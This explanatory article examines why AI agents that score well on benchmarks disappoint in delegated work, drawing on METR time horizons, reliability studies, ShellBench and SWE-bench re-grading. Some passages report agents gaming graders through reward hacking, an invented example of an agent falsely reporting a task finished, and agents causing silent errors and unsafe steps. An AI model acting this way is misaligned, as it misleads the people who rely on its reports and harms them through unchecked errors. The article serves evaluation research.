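# Why AI models that score well on benchmarks can disappoint in long delegated work

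## What a benchmark score claims and what delegated work requires

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces text of its own, including code. By late 2026 the best models score near the top of many written exams and finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person most of a day. Companies sell them as assistants that can take over hours of office work, research or software development. Many people who delegate work of that length report mistakes, rework and a need to keep checking the model's work. Researchers disagree about how big this gap between scores and working experience is, what causes it, and whether some of it comes from how people interpret the scores.

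### Benchmarks, agents and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers run an AI system and count the successes, which is roughly how David Rein, who studies AI capabilities at the evaluation nonprofit METR, defined it to Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Scores on a new benchmark usually start low and climb until there is little room left to improve, at which point the benchmark is "saturated". For example, on MMLU, a test covering history, genetics, law and many other subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

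Tests of longer work need an agent, which is a language model that uses tools (files, code, a browser, email) over many steps to pursue a goal someone has set. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score measures the model and harness together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then start the main test, in which the model attempts every task six separate times.

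A program called an automated grader marks the results. It is often a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run the agent's code on known inputs and compare the output with known answers. Rein relies on such graders because a program can verify that code works, but it is very hard to write one that can verify that a short story is good. Human reviewers at METR do look at runs that seem to have satisfied the grader without doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

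### What a time horizon means

Most benchmarks cover a narrow band of difficulty, which makes it hard to put models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR avoided this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. Rein gives three examples. Guessing which of several files contains a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it takes an engineer roughly eight hours.

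In March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR says this figure is not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a new two-hour job cannot know in advance which group it falls into.

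### One task, twice

In an invented example, a benchmark item gives an agent this task: "The folder contains one file, members.csv, with 2,000 rows. Write a script that merges rows sharing an email address, keeps the most recent phone number, and saves the result as clean.csv with the columns in this order." The agent works in a sealed-off copy of the folder. It writes thirty lines of code, runs them and stops. The grader compares clean.csv with the correct file and records a pass. The task might take a competent person half an hour, and nobody will use the result to contact the members.

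The office manager of a choral society asks an AI agent, "Can you tidy up the member list? The newsletter goes out Thursday." She is delegating, because she hands over both the task and the choice of how to do it but stays responsible for the result. The folder holds three versions of the list, and the one with the latest date is a copy of an old backup. Several married couples share an email address, so the obvious merging rule deletes one spouse. A notes column contains remarks like "phone only", which everyone in the office follows but nobody has explained. After seeing a draft, the manager decides that lapsed members should go on a separate sheet, and later she makes an exception for people who lapsed this year. The agent applies the exception to the current sheet but misses the rows it merged earlier, then reports that it has finished. The manager checks twenty rows, and they look fine.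 In February, the treasurer looks for a member's tax form and finds that the member is missing.

A grader that checked only for duplicate email addresses would pass the second result too. Quite a lot separates the two versions:

- The benchmark instructions cover everything the grader will check. The manager's message leaves out most of what she cares about, partly because it hasn't occurred to her that it needs saying.
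- The benchmark goal stays put. Hers moves as she sees drafts, which Lee describes as normal for workplaces, where people may not even agree afterwards on whether the result is any good.
- The agent gets one clean start in the benchmark. In the office it inherits other people's files, along with whatever it did to them an hour ago.
- The grader has the answers and costs next to nothing to run. The manager has no answer sheet, and her checking comes out of her own afternoon.
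- A benchmark failure costs one mark and ends there. Deleted members stay deleted until somebody notices.

METR's researchers have conceded much of this. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique by Witkin, quotes their list of ways METR's tasks differ from real ones: the tasks have automatic scoring, no other agents, few limits on resources, little penalty for a single mistake, and surroundings that change only when the agent changes them.

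The people who supply METR's task times are skilled professionals, but they are new to each project. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. When METR compared its timed contractors with the engineers who maintained METR's own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on the same problems. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the rest were estimates.

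### Explanations for the gap

Several things could make a high-scoring model disappoint over an afternoon, and more than one may be true at once.

- The grading may be lenient or faulty. Tests catch only what their writers thought to test, so an answer can pass and still be work that no colleague would accept.
- The tasks may be unrepresentative. Benchmark builders need tasks that a machine can mark, and that need filters out the messier kinds of work.
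- Models may be inconsistent between runs. An average hides this, while someone who relies on an agent every day meets the bad runs. (Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts succeed.)
- Errors may accumulate. An agent that opens the wrong version of the member list at the start can do every later step perfectly and still ruin the job.
- The agent may lack context, and the exchange with the user may be too poor to supply it. The user doesn't mention the notes column and the agent doesn't ask. The result can be a delegation failure, a departure from how the user expected the task to go, even where the output passes a test.
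- Supervision may eat the savings. Supervision cost is the human time that goes into instructing, watching, checking and repairing. Cutting back on it lets through silent errors, which the agent doesn't report and the user doesn't notice when the work comes back.

Other explanations would shrink the gap, or turn it into something other than a fact about current models.

- The evidence may describe old models. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, starting from about five. Within weeks a new model measured about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, was calling the forecasts much too conservative. Any study that takes a year to run and publish has this problem.
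- The prompts or the harness may be weak. METR's staff tune the setup before they count anything. An ordinary office may paste a vague request into whatever product it already pays for, with half the relevant files out of reach.
- Users may lack practice. Fortune (2026), in a report on agents at OpenAI, describes a few users who seem comfortable working out how to run many agents and a majority who use them sparingly and hesitantly. If that holds inside an AI company, it probably holds more strongly outside one.
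- Expectations may rise with ability. People who find that an agent can handle a one-hour job will try it on a four-hour job, so the share of disappointing afternoons could stay level while the models get much better. Complaints alone can't separate this from a lack of progress.

### Is the gap large?

For software work, there is a decent argument that this disappointment is consistent with the scores. A model with a two-hour horizon fails at about half of two-hour tasks, so a failed two-hour task should surprise only someone who read "two hours" as a guarantee. Horizons have since grown, but they are measured in the time a newcomer to the project would need, which METR found to be 5 to 18 times as long as someone who knows the project would take. Dividing a 12-hour horizon by that factor gives between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. This estimate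 is crude because the factor comes from a single codebase, but it suggests that a full afternoon of such a person's work was beyond what even the 12-hour score implied.

Some people close to the work think real ability is keeping pace with benchmark scores. Cotra rates METR's software and machine-learning tasks among the hardest and best available, and has been revising expectations upwards. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and reported that agents were taking on more complex work and succeeding more often. OpenAI specifies, though, that the tasks are well defined and that the intern works under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* highlighted that, in the same research, more than half of the successful tasks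 that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Two months later OpenAI published less flattering numbers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, completed 79% of the checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Because results varied so much by task, two colleagues could honestly disagree about whether agents work.

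Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes these data as proof of an enormous gap. Naam compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, with those from real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September with one that works out at roughly 12 minutes inside OpenAI.

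METR never measured those 26.7 hours, and it had warned that its mid-2026 task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Naam also lists objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If one request in five is impossible, a flawless agent scores exactly 80%, and a very good but imperfect one scores below that at every task length. The multiple of 33 therefore deserves little weight. The direction is much more reliable, because OpenAI itself found that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original, easier-to-verify suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that finding, adds that people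 disagree about how to interpret it. By then, METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks.

Witkin would discard the benchmark side of the comparison. METR recruited the people it timed largely from its own staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in its main dataset also have public solutions that models may have memorised. Readers of the critique replied that a flawed measure can still show growth, and that the graph is interesting because the trend is steady. That is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't much help the office manager, who needs to know how good the agent is now. That depends on the measured level of ability, which the criticisms undermine more than the trend.

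Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and long-standing sceptic of AI hype, expects people to stay busy even if the gap on individual tasks closes. He thinks an agent can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, such as knowing that "phone only" means no newsletter.

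## How success falls when tasks get longer or are repeated

A 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but few people want to delegate work at even odds. They want to know which jobs will be done right nine times in ten, or 99 times in 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's time-horizon paper, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%, so estimates for high reliability depend on assumptions about how agents fail.

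### A constant failure rate

The simplest assumption comes from radioactive decay. In each minute of a task, the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt, however far it has already got. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's results reasonably well. The formula is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The half-life is therefore the same thing as METR's 50% horizon, measured in human time. Solving for t gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability p:

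t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would reach 80% success on tasks of about 3.2 hours, 90% at 1.5 hours and 99% at just under 9 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about a tenth as long, so the agent would reach 99.9% success only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. The model also implies that if horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, agents will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%.

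We would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of similar steps and one bad step made the whole task fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has about a 50% chance of completing 693. An improvement that would barely show up on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

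### METR's logistic curve

METR fits a different curve to the same results. Its researchers plot success against the logarithm of human time, so that equal distances along the axis are equal multiples of task length, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve. In ordinary units of time the formula is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 10-hour horizon then has odds of 1 to 1 at ten hours, 2 to 1 at five hours, and 4 to 1 (which is 80%) at two and a half.

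In 2025 Ord judged that the two curves fit about equally well, and preferred the constant failure rate because it has only one number to estimate. But in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis based on a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^w). The extra number w lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant when w is 1 and falls when w is below 1. The estimates of w were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

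The choice of curve matters little near the 50% point and enormously at the reliable end. These figures are for agents that share a 10-hour horizon:

| | Constant rate | Logistic (β = 1) | Weibull (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task at 90% success | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 26 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 31 seconds |
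| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

On METR's data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did, and Ord could not tell from the data which was right. With the settings in the table, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would shrink to between 37 seconds and ten minutes at 99%. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI extended METR's logistic curve and found that a one-hour horizon shrank to less than a minute, but called this a naive extrapolation. These estimates are all highly uncertain, but they suggest that an agent with a horizon of many hours may still need someone to check jobs that take a few minutes.

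### Repairs, uneven tasks and errors that breed errors

Agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent fixed nine out of ten mistakes at every stage, its half-life would be ten times as long, but the curve would keep its shape. The shape changes if mistakes get easier or harder to fix as the work goes on, for example because some appear only when the agent runs the finished program.

People may be better than AI agents at recovering from their mistakes. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord also gave another possible explanation, which is that the results combine people of different ability, and the more able ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. Epoch AI adds that many of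 the human failures came from people who lacked the expertise or gave up, probably in part because the pay scheme rewarded moving on.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make an agent's hourly failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of a benchmark's tasks and 20 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same hourly failure rate, it would succeed on 21% of five-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds on 44%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier half.

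Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the logistic curve exactly, and so can a mix with rising rates, whenever β is 1 or less (that is, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon). METR therefore could not tell from single attempts whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task, however many tasks it added.

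Second attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If an agent's two attempts nearly always agree, its success depends mostly on which task it gets. If they often disagree, luck within the attempt matters more. Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly falls. In METR's older data release, the rate appeared to rise for the five most capable models. In the newer release, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

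These results depend on assumptions that Zhao could not check. They could also arise because a job that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. They are a good reason to drop the claim that failure rates fall during a task, but only weak evidence that the rates rise.

To separate the two readings, researchers need to vary the length of one task, as they have done with document editing. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler version in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out easy steps such as keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models' next answers got worse, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models still showed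 it, but letting models reason before answering largely removed it.

Self-conditioning matters in ordinary work, where many errors can be repaired, because an agent that has just made a mistake becomes more likely to make another while trying to fix it. It would not change the success rate in a strict chain, where every step must succeed, because the first error already fails the task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

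Repetition lowers the chance of a clean record in much the same way as length does. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of success on a given task and that its attempts are independent. Over a whole benchmark,

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Nobody knows an agent's exact chance of success on a single attempt, so researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has an estimated pass^2 of 60% on that task, because six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes.

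The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues. The agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a user, follows a written policy and makes changes such as refunds or new bookings. A program compares the final database with the correct one. A company that gets the same request from hundreds of customers needs an agent that handles it properly every time.

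Pass@k suits people who can easily pick out a good attempt. A programmer with thorough unit tests can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes, but the office manager would have to read eight member lists to choose one.

An agent's average score doesn't determine its pass^k (the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed) or its pass@k (the chance that at least one does). Suppose an agent averages 90%. If every task has the same odds, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8^8)/2, or 58%. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth never does, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. Pass^k is lowest when every task has the same odds, so raising a published average to the power k gives its minimum.

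All this applies to repeats of the same task. In each of these cases, someone who hands over eight different tasks, picked at random from the mix, has a 43% chance of getting all eight back right. Uneven success rates help only a user who knows, or can learn, which tasks the model reliably gets right.

Real agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given task. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Zhao also reports Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring four successes out of four shortens METR's 50% horizons by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. The factor would be four if the failure rate were constant and the tasks were equally hard.

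### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, tried to measure, among other things, whether a user could tell which tasks were safe to delegate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show that a system is dependable before anyone may use it.

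- **Consistency.** The researchers ran each task five times. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 at an even split. Four successes in five score 0.36. They also compared the agent's actions from run to run, and how much its costs varied.
- **Robustness.** They reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats and the names of tool functions. The score is accuracy under these conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1.
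- **Predictability.** After each task the agent rated its own confidence. Calibration measures whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.
- **Safety.** A language model looked for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check, and rated how serious each breach was.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers kept safety separate because an average can hide a rare disaster.

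Researchers tested 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out another 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In the current scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

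The overall score exaggerates the contrast somewhat. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, which helps explain why the least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes. Most agents also score above 0.9 for robustness. Weak agents therefore start with high scores and have little room to improve. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 more than halves the gap to a perfect score.

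The separate measures are more useful to someone deciding what to delegate. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Given one success and one failure, the most accurate agent on the tracker was more confident in the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its user can expect about one job in five to be wrong, but the agent's confidence gives almost no indication of which one. Most agents handle broken tools well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning reduces the worst-affected agent's accuracy by about a quarter.

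The final version of the group's work fixes two problems. The original formula gave a task zero for consistency if its runs disagreed at all, and the harness let agents find GAIA's answers in a stray file and in copies online. The general trend remained after these fixes.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out that the experiments hold the harness fixed. In practice, people make agents more dependable mainly by adding retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints. The researchers accept that another harness could produce different results.

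They are less convinced that reliability will improve on its own as models get better. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be reliable, but reply that current agents are nowhere near that. However, even short of 100%, high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At an average accuracy of 95%, its outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.81.

### Three attempts at everyday tasks

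The models on the Princeton tracker are already behind the best available. In November, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer ones on 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant for four people or replying to a clinic about an appointment. It based the jobs on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with a workspace of 188 files, some of them out of date. Nearly every model ran in five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each job in each setup, making 53,100 runs in total. Typical runs took one to three minutes, so *ShellBench* is more a test of repetition and messy files than of long tasks.

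GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of its attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%, which leaves about a quarter of tasks with mixed results. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them. Across all models and harnesses, the average was 44.4% for single attempts, 61.2% for at least one pass in three, and 28.2% for all three. Three passes are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent with an 80% chance of passing each attempt will pass three in a row about half the time.

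The choice of harness made little difference on average, although GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53% in Claude Code and 61% overall. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses tested, but it scored about the same as three others, so they had little to gain from the result.

On 90 of the tasks, an AI judge checks a list of criteria and fails the whole run if any is missed. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, mostly because agents didn't name the files they had based the decision on. The user had asked for those files, so the omission is a fault, though a much smaller one than sending four people to a closed restaurant. Without the criteria about naming sources, GPT-6 Astra's score rises to 70.5%. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures involved leaving information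 out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the missing information.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the 12 models tested. When the researchers had it mark the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Noise in the marking therefore probably explains some of the mixed results GPT-6 Astra got on a quarter of the tasks. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 90% of individual criteria, but they upheld only 64 of the 80 fails they checked.

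ShellBench also counts safety failures, meaning steps that could harm the user or that the task rules out. They occurred in 15.7% of all runs and 9.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. On one freight task, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On another task, 80% failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school, and answers that never mentioned the pickup counted as unsafe. Annotators upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked, so the true rate may well be lower. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 failed a safety criterion, and a user who checked only that the job was done would have accepted them.

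## What happens when experts re-mark work that passed the benchmark

Unit tests sometimes mark work wrongly, as ShellBench's AI judge did. Researchers have studied these errors most closely on SWE-bench Verified, which was released in 2024 and became a standard coding benchmark for new models.

### From bug report to test item

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reports a problem (an "issue"), a programmer proposes a change (a "pull request"), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. For each task, an agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code from just before the maintainers merged a fix, and has to write its own fix, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so passing them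 should show that the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The tests come with the original fix, so they sometimes require details that nobody could guess. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue is about the library ignoring a setting called "copy". A patch passes only if it produces a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which any of the three found a serious fault. This ruled out 68% of the tasks, and OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33% on it, up from 16% on the original benchmark.

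Most of these tasks are small. Reviewers estimated that 39% would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a web framework. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to long work, but it is useful for studying grading because errors have little time to accumulate and the request never changes.

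*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways a bad patch can pass. The tests may never run the faulty code, or they may run it and accept a result that is only superficially right. Tests like these also don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

### METR's maintainer study

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five models had written the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may have guessed some, since AI code has recognisable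 patterns and the human patches were already part of their projects.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of the others were close, since the maintainers rated the average human patch 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR took this as a sign that personal judgement affects the final decision, so it divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

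The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict about human and AI patches. It also depends on just 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in this example between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

On average, adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points lower than test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of issues, while maintainers would have merged a little over 20%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. All three projects had a gap, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

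METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Success falls slowly with task length on this benchmark, so a moderate drop in the success rate becomes a large drop in the horizon. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had passed the tests without fixing the problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its patches for not fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved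 code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

The gap seemed to be widening, because test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the evidence is weak (the standard error is 5.5 points). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the gap appeared to narrow. Five models are too few to show that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year, as the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from the data. METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows some progress that doesn't appear in the merge rates.

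In some ways the study put the models at a disadvantage. They had one attempt each and no feedback to respond to, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR tested only one harness, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. It doesn't claim that the models were fundamentally incapable of writing mergeable patches.

The review was lenient in other ways. METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches and told maintainers not to require new tests, though a real project might insist on them. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that projects run on every proposed change.

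The allowance for missing tests probably made a difference, judging by a smaller review that METR published in August 2025. It used 18 tasks from two large projects, which METR had also used in an experiment on developers' speed. On average, the tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours and the human fixes changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none ready to merge. All four patches that had passed the tests lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation and one had a fault in its core function.

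The staff estimated, as a very rough guess, that those four patches would take 26 minutes each to repair. That is about a third of the time the average task had taken a maintainer, so a patch that fails review may still save a lot of work.

### Newer models and real merges

METR's *Notes*, a running list of its research updates, included no repeat of the maintainer study as of 16 November 2026. The closest alternative is a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers, who also wrote the criteria they would use to decide whether to merge a solution. A patch gets zero if it fails any criterion that would make the maintainer refuse it. Otherwise, it earns credit for each criterion it meets, and some criteria count more than others. In June the best model, Claude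 Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

One task is to write a function that handles all of a program's warnings, and to use it everywhere. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass the patch. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The patch fails one of the maintainer's essential criteria.

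These results show that strong models still had trouble meeting maintainers' standards in mid-2026. They don't show whether METR's gap has grown or shrunk, because the tasks are different and there is no test-only score for the same patches. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Its leaderboard has since moved to a newer version of the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.

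Merge rates in ordinary use are higher than in METR's study. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. These figures aren't comparable with METR's because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask it for changes before they merge, and because the count includes easier work such as documentation, where the rate was 84%.

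Merging doesn't prove that a patch works, either, because maintainers accept some patches that contain silent errors. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged AI changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen did so by the researchers' criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

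The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for things the issue hadn't asked for. One original fix addressed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

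The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, just above the best score at the time.

However, OpenAI also found 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which isn't requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. This is an example of contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers.

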